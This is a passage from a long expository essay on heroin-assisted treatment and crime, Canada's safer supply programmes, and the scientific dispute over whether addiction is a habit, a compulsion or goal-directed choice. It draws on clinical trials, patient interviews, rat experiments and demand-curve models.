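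In the other six trials heroin had no clear advantage, partly because crime also fell among patients on methadone. An earlier review, *Heroin maintenance for chronic heroin-dependent individuals* (2010), pooled two trials and found that heroin patients had a 36% lower risk of going to prison than the comparison group. Across four trials their risk of committing any crime was 20% lower, but the plausible range ran from 39% lower to 4% higher, so the difference could have been chance. Some of the fall in crime in both groups may have happened without either drug, because people who enter treatment at a low point tend to improve somewhat anyway.

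If patients had been stealing to pay for heroin, their thefts should have fallen along with their spending on drugs. Three of the ten trials reported lower spending that could explain the fall in crime, but the others did not report spending. Patients who used less street heroin committed fewer possession offences, but did not consistently steal or deal less. Changes in work and social life explained little of the fall in crime. Free heroin could plausibly cut crime by reducing the need for money, but the trials barely tested this.

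Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Crime Reduction* quotes Denis Ribeaud's 2004 analysis of Swiss police records for patients who stayed in treatment for four years without a break. Recorded shoplifting, burglary, vehicle theft and drug selling fell sharply among both heavy and moderate offenders. Ribeaud checked whether the police had become more lenient towards patients and concluded that they had not. But about half of all patients had left within four years, and those who stayed were probably doing better than those who left.

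The change was smaller in Norway's clinics. Eide and colleagues found that 46 per cent of patients reported committing an offence in the three months before starting treatment. By the latest assessment, 29 per cent of patients had stopped reporting offences and 8 per cent had begun reporting them. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have stopped anyway.

Patients' accounts explain why selling drugs became less attractive. *Patients’ satisfaction with heroin-assisted treatment* (2023) draws on interviews with 26 Norwegian patients one or two months after they started treatment. Ingrid had spent more than €200 a day on drugs, which she paid for by packing and selling drugs on the street and sometimes by selling sex. Anne and her partner had needed €600 a day between them to avoid withdrawal. Fredrik found two clinic visits a day impractical, but said they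 were "peanuts" compared with raising money. People had waited years for the treatment, and the researchers interviewed them early in it, at or just outside the clinic.

### Nights, holidays and cocaine

The same patients still seemed to plan ahead, and they bought drugs when the clinic's supply fell short. The afternoon dose wore off during the evening, many disliked the methadone they took home for the night, and some bought street heroin to avoid waking up ill. Reidar bought heroin when staff reduced his dose. Stian arranged an illegal supply of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, before a holiday where he could take methadone but not heroin.

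A guaranteed supply also has to be large enough to stop people seeking more. Patients whose supply was guaranteed but too small went on buying drugs. A clinic gives a patient a dose today and an assurance of another tomorrow. A full dose satisfies the body for some hours, so a patient may stop seeking whether or not he trusts the clinic.

Clinic rules also gave patients a reason to deceive staff. When Turid admitted taking some pills, staff reduced her heroin dose because mixing the two is dangerous. She said she would not tell them next time. Although the clinic forbids it, Thomas injected in his groin because long-term injectors may have few other usable veins.

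No clinic supplies cocaine, so patients who use it still have to find money and dealers, as they did for heroin before treatment. Ribeaud's police records suggested that Swiss patients used less cocaine after starting treatment, perhaps because they spent less time among dealers, but some kept using it. Meyer, Rist and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring why patients in heroin-assisted treatment are getting incarcerated*, identified 26 of 165 patients at a Basel clinic who had gone to prison while in treatment, and interviewed 22 of them. Twenty-one had a diagnosis of cocaine use disorder. One forged cheques to pay for cocaine although he expected to get caught. Another shoplifted and sold sex.

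Most of the Basel offences were less serious. Sixteen of the 22 patients had gone to prison because of fines for riding trams or trains without a ticket. One man said that with ten francs left before payday, he would rather buy tobacco, and perhaps a beer, than a ticket. Unpaid fines grew as reminders arrived, and several patients had stopped opening their letters. Patients who read the letters in time could have paid the fine or done community service instead.

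These patients come closer to the passive image than anyone in the San Francisco camps. They scored an average of 20 out of 30 on a test of memory, attention and reasoning, where anything below 26 suggests impairment. Their vocabulary was normal for the population, and Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign that drug use and the way the patients lived had reduced their abilities later in life. That is possible, but they did not test the 139 patients who had stayed out of prison, so the study cannot show whether cocaine use and poor test scores were more common among those who went to prison.

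Patients on ordinary maintenance also continue to use other drugs. *Persisting high rates of mental health disorders in patients* reports on 1,624 people whom doctors assessed six years after the study began. About 21 per cent still used opioids beyond those prescribed, 22.5 per cent used benzodiazepines and 8 per cent used cocaine. The study had started with 2,694 patients. Of these, 131 had died, and the others who were not assessed may well have been doing worse than those who were.

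### The free afternoon

A patient who no longer spends all day looking for heroin has to find something else to do. A worker in a British treatment service, quoted in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, said that when people start maintenance "you make them redundant". Other interviewees said boredom could trigger a return to heroin.

The Norwegian patients differed on whether they welcomed the free time. Turid could now look around for opportunities, and Birger was about to start his first job, which staff had helped him find. Thomas sat in an empty flat with no idea what to do, and it frightened him. He still went into the centre of Oslo or Bergen to sell drugs, as did others he knew, perhaps only because they had nothing else to do. Stian and some other patients were looking for a room near the clinic to rehearse music in. Ingrid was satisfied with a routine close to the passive image of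 addiction. She called attending the clinic "a very nice job" and described waking up, going there, and then going home to sleep on the couch for two hours.

Patients' complaints of having too little to do suggest that they wanted more than to lie still. But the researchers postponed interviews when patients were too intoxicated to take part, so they were less likely to hear from the most sedated. Many patients also did not take up the job training, courses and psychologists that staff offered.

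Kyrkjebø-Urheim, Andersen and Ellefsen (2024), in *Patients’ perceptions of quality of life in heroin-assisted treatment*, interviewed six Bergen patients after one month of treatment and five of them again after six. The 2023 study used some of the same interviews, so the two are not independent. One patient, Tore, used to spend whole days looking for his next dose. After six months he felt healthier and was getting things done. Patients also said that two visits a day made it hard to plan anything else, and some used other drugs to numb memories of violence and exploitation that the heroin had not removed.

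Few of the patients prescribed heroin found work. At the start, 6 of the 122 Norwegian patients who answered had a job or were studying. By the latest assessment, 11 per cent had started work or study and 3 per cent had stopped. In Basel, all 22 interviewees lived on welfare or disability payments. This is weak evidence that prescribed heroin keeps people from working, because the Norwegian patients were 45 on average when they started, few had much schooling, and about two thirds of those in treatment in 2024 received a disability pension. Of Norwegian patients on ordinary maintenance, 83 per cent also had no occupation.

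Eide and colleagues also found that 44 per cent of patients said they were often hungry at the start, and 54 per cent said so after a year of free heroin. This counts against the idea that heroin users go hungry only because they spend their food money on the drug. It does not show that heroin made them too listless to eat, since patients who used amphetamine, which costs money, reported more hunger than the others. Over the whole period, 22 per cent of patients said they were better able to afford food and 7 per cent less able.

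### A surgeon on morphine

Most patients in these clinics had been poor, ill and out of work for years. Historians often cite William Halsted, the first chief of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, as an example of what a secure supply can do for someone with a career.

In 1884 and 1885 the surgeon William Halsted tested cocaine as a local anaesthetic, partly on himself, and became dependent on it. Although he could get it legally, it ruined his practice in New York. After treatment in a psychiatric hospital he was taking morphine instead, and he kept taking it while he ran the surgery department at Johns Hopkins Hospital, trained a generation of American surgeons and helped introduce rubber gloves to surgery. William Osler, the chief physician at Johns Hopkins, wrote in a private history, sealed until 1969, that Halsted could never get below three grains of morphine a day (about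 200 milligrams) and could work comfortably on that amount. Osler had believed Halsted was cured until he saw him with severe chills, about six months after Halsted became chief surgeon.

Halsted had a salary and professional access to morphine, so he did not need a dealer, and his drug seeking probably consisted mostly of hiding his use. He was often absent and took long summers away from Baltimore, so nobody knows what he would have achieved without morphine. His case may not be typical, because a surgeon ruined by morphine would not have become famous. But his career shows that it is possible to do demanding work while taking morphine every day. His months on cocaine show that a legal supply does not protect users from the drug's own effects.

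Some less privileged people had legal supplies too. British doctors could maintain dependent patients on the drug they preferred, while American authorities shut down morphine maintenance in the 1920s, according to a history quoted in *An ethical defense of safer supply*.

### Canada's safer supply

Canada has recently tried a looser arrangement called "safer supply", in which programmes prescribe pharmaceutical drugs to people who would otherwise buy from dealers. More than 40,000 Canadians died of overdoses in eight years, mostly because of fentanyl. *Barriers and facilitators to safer supply pilot program implementation in Canada* explains that the programmes are meant to prevent deaths, and that officials do not class them as treatment for addiction. Several expanded quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many prescribe tablets of hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, which people can take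 home.

Participants' own reports are encouraging. In *Comprehensive substance use services within primary care settings*, staff and clients in London, Ontario, said that the prescriptions brought people into medical care who had been getting very little of it. Interviewees also complained that the choice of drugs was too narrow. The interviews covered only 20 clients, all still in contact with the programme.

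In Vancouver, the supervised consumption site Insite began prescribing powdered fentanyl for use on the premises in April 2022. *Safe Supply at Insite, North America's First Supervised Consumption Site* (Fairbairn, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one patient, a man in his fifties with no fixed address. After he got the prescription, he used fewer street drugs and came to the site more often. A single case cannot show how often that happens, but it fits the Norwegian evidence that people buy less when the clinic supplies the drug they want.

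The results look worse for British Columbia as a whole. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* reports that after safer supply began, opioid hospitalisations rose there relative to other provinces, while deaths did not change significantly. An earlier study had found fewer overdose deaths among people who received the prescriptions than among similar people who did not. Both results can be true if some of the prescribed drugs reached other people.

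Passing prescribed drugs to others is called diversion, and some patients have used their prescribed opioids as currency to buy illegal drugs. A fentanyl user who is prescribed weaker tablets can trade them instead of begging or stealing. A secure supply can therefore finance drug seeking if it isn't the drug the patient wants and nobody watches him take it. The researchers who compared provinces think diversion probably explains the rise in hospitalisations, but they did not measure it, and changes in the street supply could also have contributed.

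Supervision prevents most diversion, but makes it harder to tell what helps patients. Heroin patients see nurses twice a day and can get help with debts, housing and medical appointments. According to the University of Oslo's *They receive heroin as medicine*, Norwegian patients and staff called the treatment "more than a medicine" and considered the close contact an important part of it. Smart found two trials comparing injected heroin with other injected opioids under the same kind of supervision, with no significant difference in cost or in patients' quality of life. The extra benefit of heroin over oral methadone may come partly from the injecting or the staff. The Baltimore trial suggests that patients can cut their illegal income with very little counselling, as long as they get an opioid that works.

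### Whether the supply will last

A patient's behaviour may also depend on how long he expects the supply to continue. Norway opened its clinics as a five-year pilot, and the heroin trials lasted between six and twelve months, so most patients were guaranteed a supply only for a limited time. Martin, one of the Norwegian patients, liked the clinic but asked "how long will it last?" Thomas had already seen another pilot programme close suddenly.

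Patients who inject their doses in front of a nurse cannot hoard them, but they can stay in touch with their old dealers in case the clinic closes. Researchers have not tested whether doubt about the future makes patients do this. The question matters for any comparison with a machine that can plan years ahead. Stian's holiday shows only that a patient may arrange another supply when he expects a gap.

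Some Canadians have faced a gap in their supply since safer supply programmes in Ontario closed. "I won't make it without this program" (Ali, Sprakes and colleagues, 2025) is a study of these closures.

In Norway, a year of heroin-assisted treatment costs about a million kroner per patient. Eide and colleagues recommended keeping the two clinics but not opening more, because only 76 of the 165 places were filled at the end of 2025. By then, 35 patients had moved to ordinary maintenance treatment, which costs less and takes up less of the day. *Får heroin av staten* (Klokstad, 2026) reports that the two clinics will become permanent in 2027, a decision that patients who started in 2022 had waited more than four years for.

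## The theory that drug seeking becomes a habit

Thomas, the Norwegian patient who still went into town to sell drugs while on prescribed heroin, may have been bored. The trip might also have become a habit after years of repetition, so that familiar streets and the time of day could set it off whether or not he needed the money. Habit is central to the best-known account of how addiction develops, by Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at the University of Cambridge.

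### From choice to habit to compulsion

Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, describes three stages. At first, drug seeking is goal-directed. People look for a drug because they want its effects, and their seeking depends on how much they value it at the time. After many repetitions, seeking becomes a habit that cues such as a dealer's street or the end of a meal set off directly, regardless of how much the person now values the drug. In some people, the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to restrain behaviour, then loses control of the habit, and they keep seeking the drug despite the harm. Everitt calls this stage compulsion, a "must do" rather than a "must have".

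Everitt ties the stages to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The rewarding effect of cocaine depends mostly on the lower, or ventral, striatum, where the drug raises dopamine. In the upper, or dorsal, striatum, the inner part supports actions chosen for their results and the outer part supports habits. Everitt argues that, with repetition, control of drug seeking passes from the ventral to the dorsal striatum and ends in the outer part.

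Much of the evidence comes from rats that pressed a lever for cocaine through long delays, encouraged by a signal that had accompanied the drug. Early in training, blocking dopamine in the inner part of the dorsal striatum disrupted their seeking, but blocking it in the outer part did not. After weeks of training, only blocking it in the outer part disrupted seeking. Rats that received an infusion for every press did not show this shift, though they had taken as much cocaine over the same period. On this evidence, habits form when seeking is drawn out, unreliable and full of cues, as it often is on the street.

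Everitt thinks the important event in addiction is losing control of a habit, not forming one. Rats that work for food also form habits, though more slowly than rats working for cocaine or alcohol, and he writes that drug-seeking habits "alone should not be equated with addiction".

### How a habit differs from a compulsion

Suppose a man has bought heroin from the same dealer for ten years, and a friend tells him that the dealer now sells powder with almost no heroin in it. If his buying is goal-directed, he goes to another dealer that day. If it is a habit, he may find himself at the old dealer's door the next morning, but he stops going after a few useless bags. If it is a compulsion, he keeps going back however many useless bags he buys.

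| What controls the seeking | When the person learns that the drug has lost its value | After the person has tried it again several times |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed choice | Seeking falls at once | Seeking stays low |
| Habit | Seeking continues | Seeking falls |
| Compulsion | Seeking continues | Seeking continues |

The distinction follows *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020), a critique of the theory by a psychologist at the University of Exeter. Hogarth argues that habit theorists need compulsion because an ordinary habit would weaken once the drug brought more misery than relief, so habit alone cannot explain why people keep using for years.

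### Testing a rat for habit

Experimenters test whether an action is a habit by making its result less valuable and seeing whether the animal carries on, a method called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of that food somewhere else, or makes it ill after it has eaten the food. Finally, the rat gets the lever back for a few minutes, but pressing delivers nothing. If pressing still delivered the unwanted food, a rat acting from habit could learn to stop, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its pressing was goal-directed.

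The method is hard to use with injected cocaine. Making a rat ill does not easily put it off a drug it never tastes, and cocaine stimulates the rat so much that its lever pressing is hard to interpret. Many experimenters therefore use two levers in sequence. Pressing the seeking lever only makes a taking lever appear, and pressing the taking lever delivers cocaine. The experimenter can then stop the taking lever from delivering cocaine and test whether the rat still presses the seeking lever.

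Veros, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, gave rats a taking lever that delivered nothing for 13 days, then counted presses on the seeking lever during a five-minute test. They restored the cocaine for two days and repeated the test. A rat that presses 40 times when the taking lever works and 12 times when it does not scores 12 ÷ 40, or 30 per cent, and counts as goal-directed. If it presses 36 times instead of 12, it scores 90 per cent and counts as habitual. They set the limit for goal-directed seeking at 70 per cent and the threshold for habit at 80. These cut-offs are conventions, and a "habitual" rat with a score of 80 has still cut its seeking by a fifth.

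In experiments, rats with little training stopped seeking cocaine when the taking lever no longer worked, while rats with long training kept seeking it. Switching off the outer part of the dorsal striatum made the long-trained rats responsive to the lever's failure again, which is good evidence that this region sustains the habit.

Hogarth has two objections to applying such results to people. First, nearly all the habits appeared in rats that had only one lever in each session. Rats with two levers for different rewards generally kept adjusting to what each reward was worth, and most drug users also have more than one option. Second, habitual rats cut back as soon as pressing delivered the devalued drug again, and people who seek drugs outside the laboratory usually do get them.

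Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, found an exception to both points. When 25 thirsty rats could choose between water and cocaine, 24 preferred water. Even after drinking as much as they wanted, the rats kept choosing water, though at first they left about half of it undrunk. They came to prefer cocaine only after several sessions. The rats were slow to adjust even though they had a choice and experienced its results. But their rigid behaviour kept them away from cocaine, so habit does not always favour the drug.

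### Seeking cocaine at the risk of a shock

Experimenters test for compulsion by punishing drug seeking. In the version Everitt describes, rats complete about ten rounds of seeking and taking in a session. On a random half of the rounds, pressing the seeking lever brings a mild foot shock, and the taking lever does not appear. On the other rounds, the rat gets cocaine as usual, so it risks a shock each time it seeks the drug.

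Rats with a short history of taking cocaine all stopped seeking it when the shocks began, but about 20 per cent of those with a long history continued. Several laboratories have reported a similar minority, although at least one other group's results differed. Everitt compares the figure with estimates that 20 to 30 per cent of people who use drugs lose control of their use. The match may be partly coincidence, since a stronger shock would presumably have stopped more rats.

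The rats that continued had low activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger, in the prefrontal cortex. A high dose of the antidepressant citalopram, which raises serotonin, reduced their seeking. In another experiment, researchers used light to stimulate part of the prefrontal cortex in persistent rats. The rats then sought less cocaine under punishment. Switching off the same area made the other rats persist. These experiments support the idea that a loss of prefrontal control lets seeking continue despite harm, but they do not show that the seeking was a habit.

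Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023), in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, tested that directly. They measured habit in 54 rats before and after four days in which a third of the rounds brought a shock. To devalue cocaine, they injected each rat with an amount matched to its usual intake just before the test. The male rats were mostly habitual beforehand. Males that gave in to the punishment became more goal-directed afterwards, while those that resisted it stayed habitual. Females that gave in were goal-directed both times, and resistant females were habitual both times.

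Whether a rat's seeking was habitual before punishment did not predict whether it would resist punishment. Habitual seeking after punishment correlated modestly with resistance (0.43 in females and 0.35 in males, though the male result could have been chance). Some resistant rats were goal-directed. Rats working for food showed the same pattern, so failing to drop a habit under punishment is not specific to cocaine.

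A rat may also accept shocks because it values cocaine highly. Hogarth collected 15 studies that measured both resistance to punishment and the value of the drug, for example by counting how many presses a rat would make for one dose. In 11 of them, the resistant rats also valued the drug more. This count somewhat overstates the link, because five of the 11 studies sorted rats with a test battery that already included willingness to work for the drug. The rats labelled vulnerable were therefore bound to score higher on that measure. Without those five, the resistant rats valued the drug more in six of the remaining ten studies.

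### Tests with people

In a 2016 study in *Science*, Karen Ersche, a Cambridge neuroscientist, and her colleagues tested 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of addiction. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reprints the study with notes. Participants saw pictures of animals and learned by trial and error which response to each one earned points, which came with a picture of a second animal. The researchers then told participants that some of these second animals no longer came with points, and asked them to respond only when doing so would still earn points.

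The cocaine users kept responding for rewards that had lost their value more often than the comparison group did, although both groups responded equally often for rewards that still had value. In another part of the study, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other. When the researchers disconnected one wrist, the cocaine users pressed needlessly no more often than the comparison group, even after long practice. But they were worse at avoiding real shocks. The researchers concluded that punishment is an ineffective treatment for cocaine addiction.

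The paper's title, "Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction", goes too far, because cocaine-dependent patients in the voucher trials stayed abstinent longer when they could earn a reward. Pressing a button for points in a laboratory is also a new behaviour with no connection to cocaine. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026) point out in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* that such tasks measure a general readiness to form habits, but a person's drug seeking might be habitual even if the rest of his behaviour is not.

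Hogarth reviewed 11 devaluation tests in people who used drugs, including two from the 2016 study. Eight found no greater reliance on habit in drug users or in the more dependent among them. In three of these eight, researchers reduced the value of tobacco to smokers by giving them cigarettes, health warnings or a nicotine spray, and the more dependent smokers cut back as much as the others. But those participants were young adults, not patients, and habits may take longer to form.

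In the three tests that did find more habit, the drug users had also learned the task less well. Suppose a participant knows how to respond to the fox but never noticed that the fox leads to the rabbit. When the researcher says that rabbits no longer earn points, the participant keeps responding to the fox. This looks like habit, but he is trying to win points and lacks the information he needs. Hogarth thinks drug users were less engaged in these tasks, perhaps because of general difficulties with motivation or thinking.

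Ersche's own data partly support him. Addiction explained about 13 per cent of the variation in habitual responding. Adding other factors raised this to 31 per cent, mainly because of poor learning during training and stressful life events, both of which were stronger predictors than addiction. Her team acknowledged that the habits might result from poor goal-directed learning rather than unusually strong habit learning. The difference between the groups remained after they adjusted for how well participants could hold back a response, which they tested separately. The researchers did not follow participants from before they used cocaine, so the study cannot show whether the drug, stress or something earlier impaired their learning.

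### The two-stage task

Another test separates planning from repeating whatever paid last time. A player chooses between two shapes, A and B. Choosing A leads to a green pair of pictures 70 per cent of the time and to a yellow pair 30 per cent of the time. Choosing B reverses these odds. The player then picks one picture from the pair and may win money. Each picture's chance of paying changes slowly during the game.

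Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the yellow pair, which A rarely leads to, and wins. Someone acting from habit chooses A again because it was followed by a win. Someone who uses the layout of the game chooses B because it leads to yellow more often. Researchers call the first strategy model-free control and the second model-based control.

Players who plan win only a little more often. If the best yellow picture wins 60 per cent of the time and the best green one wins 40 per cent, choosing B wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 per cent of the time, and choosing A wins 46 per cent. A tired or bored player might reasonably not bother to plan, and people do plan more when researchers raise the stakes. Of the nine tests of drug use that Hogarth collected, four found less planning or more repetition in drug users or more dependent people. None of the nine checked whether participants had understood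 the game.

Gambling studies have similarly mixed results. Van Timmeren and Clark describe three in which people with gambling problems planned less than others. In another, 30 regular slot-machine players did the task both in a café and in a casino where people were playing the machines. If addiction cues switch people into habit, the players should have planned less in the casino, but they planned more. In a virtual-reality version, people with and without gambling problems also planned more in the casino.

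### The dispute since 2024

In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) question whether "compulsion" is the right word for addiction. They describe a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was also dependent on alcohol and gambled pathologically. He could hardly bear to postpone his rituals, which he needed to cope with distressing thoughts. His craving for alcohol came unexpectedly when something reminded him of drinking, and his craving to gamble usually came at six in the evening, when he used to play online.

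Heinz and colleagues' main objection is that a rat gets its shock within seconds, while a drinker's liver disease may take decades to develop. They also note that 10 to 20 per cent of alcohol-dependent patients stop or cut down greatly without professional help. They accept that habits contribute to addiction, as a matter of degree, and that people can change their habits by reflecting on what they do.

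Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replied that punishment does not have to be immediate, because most addicted patients know about the harm and continue anyway. This is a weak answer because a person who gives little weight to the future, as many opioid-dependent people do in tests of delay discounting, may make a poor choice to accept a distant harm. Immediate harms, such as being robbed while sedated, are better evidence of compulsion, but people in withdrawal may still judge them worth the relief.

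Ersche also wrote that habit theorists do not claim that drug use is always habitual or that addicted people become "autonomous robots". She conceded that although drug taking in a stable setting may become a habit, on unpredictable occasions it may stay goal-directed and still get out of control.

Hogarth (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and scientific racism in compulsion theory of human addiction*, made the opposite criticism, that Heinz's group had conceded too much to habit. He now counted 15 tests in people, 12 of which contradicted the habit theory, and accused its supporters of citing mainly the other three. He compared them to researchers who had attributed differences in intelligence scores to race without considering social disadvantage.

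One of Hogarth's complaints was that Ersche's team had entered addiction into their 2016 analysis before learning. If cocaine use and poor learning tend to occur together, the analysis attributes whatever they jointly explain to the one entered first. Hogarth presumed that the effect of addiction would have disappeared in the reverse order, but he did not rerun the analysis. Ersche objected that Hogarth had compared studies qualitatively instead of pooling their numbers. That is a fair criticism, since small studies can each miss a modest effect, though Hogarth expects that a pooled effect would be small.

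Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, rejected the comparison with racism and denied that habits are an intellectual defect, since nobody could drive while holding a conversation without them. They found no overall loss of goal-directed behaviour in addiction, but argued that drug use itself can become a habit in certain circumstances, such as stress. They cited a 2024 meta-analysis of animal alcohol studies that found a gradual shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour. By then, Heinz's group and Ersche agreed that addicted people can plan, and disagreed mostly about definitions and about whether habit and planning are separate systems.

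### New evidence from the striatum

Earlier research had linked ordinary habits to stronger connections onto cells in the outer part of the dorsal striatum. Veros and colleagues expected to find the same in rats with a cocaine habit. They classified 17 rats as goal-directed and 12 as habitual, then measured how strongly cells in this region responded to signals from other cells. The responses were equally strong in both groups and in rats that had received only salt water.

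The researchers saw a possible change in how much chemical messenger the incoming fibres release, but they call that result preliminary. The experiment is compatible with earlier work in which switching off this region ended a cocaine habit, because the region could control behaviour without the particular change they looked for. But the theory still lacks the expected physical trace of a drug habit. The experiment also shows that forming a habit is far from inevitable, since more than half the rats were still adjusting their behaviour to the drug's value after weeks of training.

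*Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025) describes rats with inflammation in the inner part of the striatum. Unlike healthy rats, they did not form food habits, and they worked harder for food. Earlier researchers had found that damage to this region made behaviour habitual, so injury there can either promote habits or prevent them.

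### A day that does not go to plan

The theory fits some parts of a heroin user's day well. After enough trips, Frank and Felix probably reached their hiding place under the freeways with little thought. Phoning the usual seller on waking could be a habit too. In both cases, a familiar situation sets off an action that the person has performed many times.

When the seller does not answer, the person needs a response that he may never have practised. Isaac turned to his friends' sellers, and Lucas phoned his supplier in another city. A habit links a known situation to a known action, so it cannot supply a new plan. Van Timmeren and Clark accept that the planning needed to get drugs, or to find new money for gambling, challenges habit theory. Rats have also learned to solve a different puzzle each day to get cocaine.

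A defender of the theory could answer that habit starts the search for drugs and planning carries it out. A woman who felt the first chill of withdrawal would go out for heroin before considering whether it was worth having, then use her ingenuity to get it. The lever experiments do not rule this out, because a rat with one lever has nothing to plan. But most of the search would then be goal-directed, and habit would explain only why it began.

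The heroin clinics offer a rough devaluation test of that beginning. Patients want street heroin much less for some hours after a clinic dose, and they bought less of it. If the theory is right, compulsion should have been common among these patients, whom ordinary treatment had not helped. Yet many cut back sharply, and some of those who kept buying had practical reasons. Habit is harder to exclude, because a habit of buying street heroin would also fade as patients found that an extra bag added little. Researchers would have to follow patients through their first days at the clinic to separate habit from choice, because that is when a habit should outlast the need for the drug. The trials measured street heroin use over months.

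## The theory that drug seeking stays goal-directed

Some heroin patients bought street drugs when staff cut their dose or when the afternoon injection wore off, as if they knew what another bag was worth to them at that moment. Hogarth thinks most addictive behaviour works this way. In his 2020 paper criticising the habit theory, he argues instead that dependent people seek drugs because they expect a great deal from them, and that they still choose drugs for that reason after years of use.

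### What makes a drug worth more

In Hogarth's account, people who find a drug more rewarding seek it more often. Some people also get relief from the drug when they are in withdrawal or pain, or when they feel anxious or depressed. When one of these states returns, they expect more from the drug than they did before, and they use whatever they know about how to get it.

Suppose a woman gave up heroin a month ago. Ordinarily, she might value staying off heroin at 50 on some scale and a bag of heroin at 30. After she quarrels with her sister, the value of a bag rises to 70, and she phones her old seller. By morning it is back at 30 and she regrets the call, although she was doing what she most wanted when she made it. In Hogarth's view, addiction is a disorder because distress can override a person's other goals in this way, even if nothing about the behaviour is automatic.

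Many other researchers trace relapse to distress, but they usually think distress triggers drug seeking automatically, much as a dealer's street does in the habit theory. This account and the goal-directed theory make different predictions about unfamiliar situations. A habit of seeking heroin when distressed can form only if the same action has repeatedly been rewarded in that state. But someone who seeks heroin because she expects relief can try a method she has never used while distressed, such as calling a number a friend gave her last week.

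### What people will pay

Psychologists often measure a drug's value with a purchase task, in which people say how much they would buy at a series of rising prices. In the opioid version described in *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, prices run from $0 to $30. The purchases are usually imaginary, but in the alcohol version people give similar answers when they repeat the task, and their answers correlate with what they do in a laboratory when the drinks are real.

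Plotting the amount against the price gives a demand curve. *Toward a Predictive Model of Success in Contingency Management* gives a formula that researchers fit to the answers:

Q = Q₀ · 10^(s(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1))

Q is the amount a person would take at price C, and Q₀ is the amount they would take if the drug were free. The number α sets how fast consumption falls as the price rises, so a keener buyer has a lower α. The constant s sets the range the curve covers.

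Suppose a man would use ten bags of heroin a day if they were free, and s is 2. On an ordinary day his α is 0.002. At $10 a bag, αQ₀C is 0.002 × 10 × 10, or 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.819. Subtracting 1 and doubling gives −0.363, and 10 to that power is about 0.43, so he buys about 4.3 bags. In withdrawal, suppose his α halves to 0.001.

| Price of a bag | Bags on an ordinary day | Spending on an ordinary day | Bags in withdrawal | Spending in withdrawal |
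|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | $0 | 10 | $0 |
| $5 | 6.5 | $32 | 8.0 | $40 |
| $10 | 4.3 | $43 | 6.5 | $65 |
| $20 | 2.2 | $44 | 4.3 | $87 |
| $30 | 1.3 | $38 | 3.0 | $91 |

Researchers summarise such a curve with a few measures. Intensity is the amount taken when the drug is free, which is ten bags in both states. Maximum spending is about $45 on an ordinary day, at around $15 a bag, and about $91 in withdrawal, at around $29 a bag. The breakpoint is the price at which the person stops buying. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* treats falling to zero at high prices as a common-sense requirement, but with these numbers the formula always predicts at least a tenth of a bag, even at a million dollars. Because the formula never reaches zero, researchers have to take the breakpoint from people's answers or use another formula.

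Hogarth reports that people with more severe dependence consistently show higher demand, whether or not they are in treatment. Demand also rises in withdrawal and is higher among people with depression or anxiety. If addiction made people insensitive to cost, as the compulsion theory holds, severity should correlate best with the breakpoint, the highest price they will pay. Reviews have found that severity correlates more consistently with intensity, the amount they would use if the drug were free. Hogarth concludes that dependent people want the drug more, not that they ignore its price.

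The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because breakpoint may be a cruder measure. *Daily assessments of behavioral economic indices and drinking among rural‐residing adults* suggests this explanation for one of its results. Adults with risky drinking answered daily surveys, and their intensity and maximum spending on one day predicted how much they drank the next, but their breakpoint did not. They also drank less after days when they spent more of their time on activities without alcohol. Hogarth cites one study that goes against his view, in which student drinkers with a family history of alcoholism took less account of imagined next-day responsibilities.

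### Tobacco or chocolate

Researchers also measure a drug's value by having people choose repeatedly between the drug and something else. Hogarth reports that people with more severe dependence on heroin, cocaine, alcohol or tobacco choose the drug more often. In one study, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more, but their choices changed as much as the others' when the food reward grew or the alcohol was delayed.

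To test whether distress raises a drug's expected value, experimenters have to change a subject's state and then see what the subject does before it can learn anything new. *Depressive statements prime goal-directed alcohol-seeking in individuals who report drinking to cope* describes an experiment in which Hutcheson and colleagues did this with rats. Rats in heroin withdrawal worked harder at a new action for getting heroin, although the action produced no heroin during the test and had never done so while they were in withdrawal. Only rats that had previously taken heroin in withdrawal did this. They seem to have learned that heroin is worth more in that state, which researchers call incentive learning, and then applied that knowledge to the new action.

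Hogarth, He and colleagues (2015), in *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking favouring an incentive learning account*, tried something similar with 44 young smokers, whom they had asked not to smoke for at least three hours. Pressing one key could win points for cigarettes, and pressing another, points for chocolate. After 30 practice choices, the smokers chose tobacco 71 per cent of the time. They then had ten minutes outside to smoke as much of a cigarette as they wished, and their desire to smoke fell from nearly 6 to under 3 on a seven-point scale.

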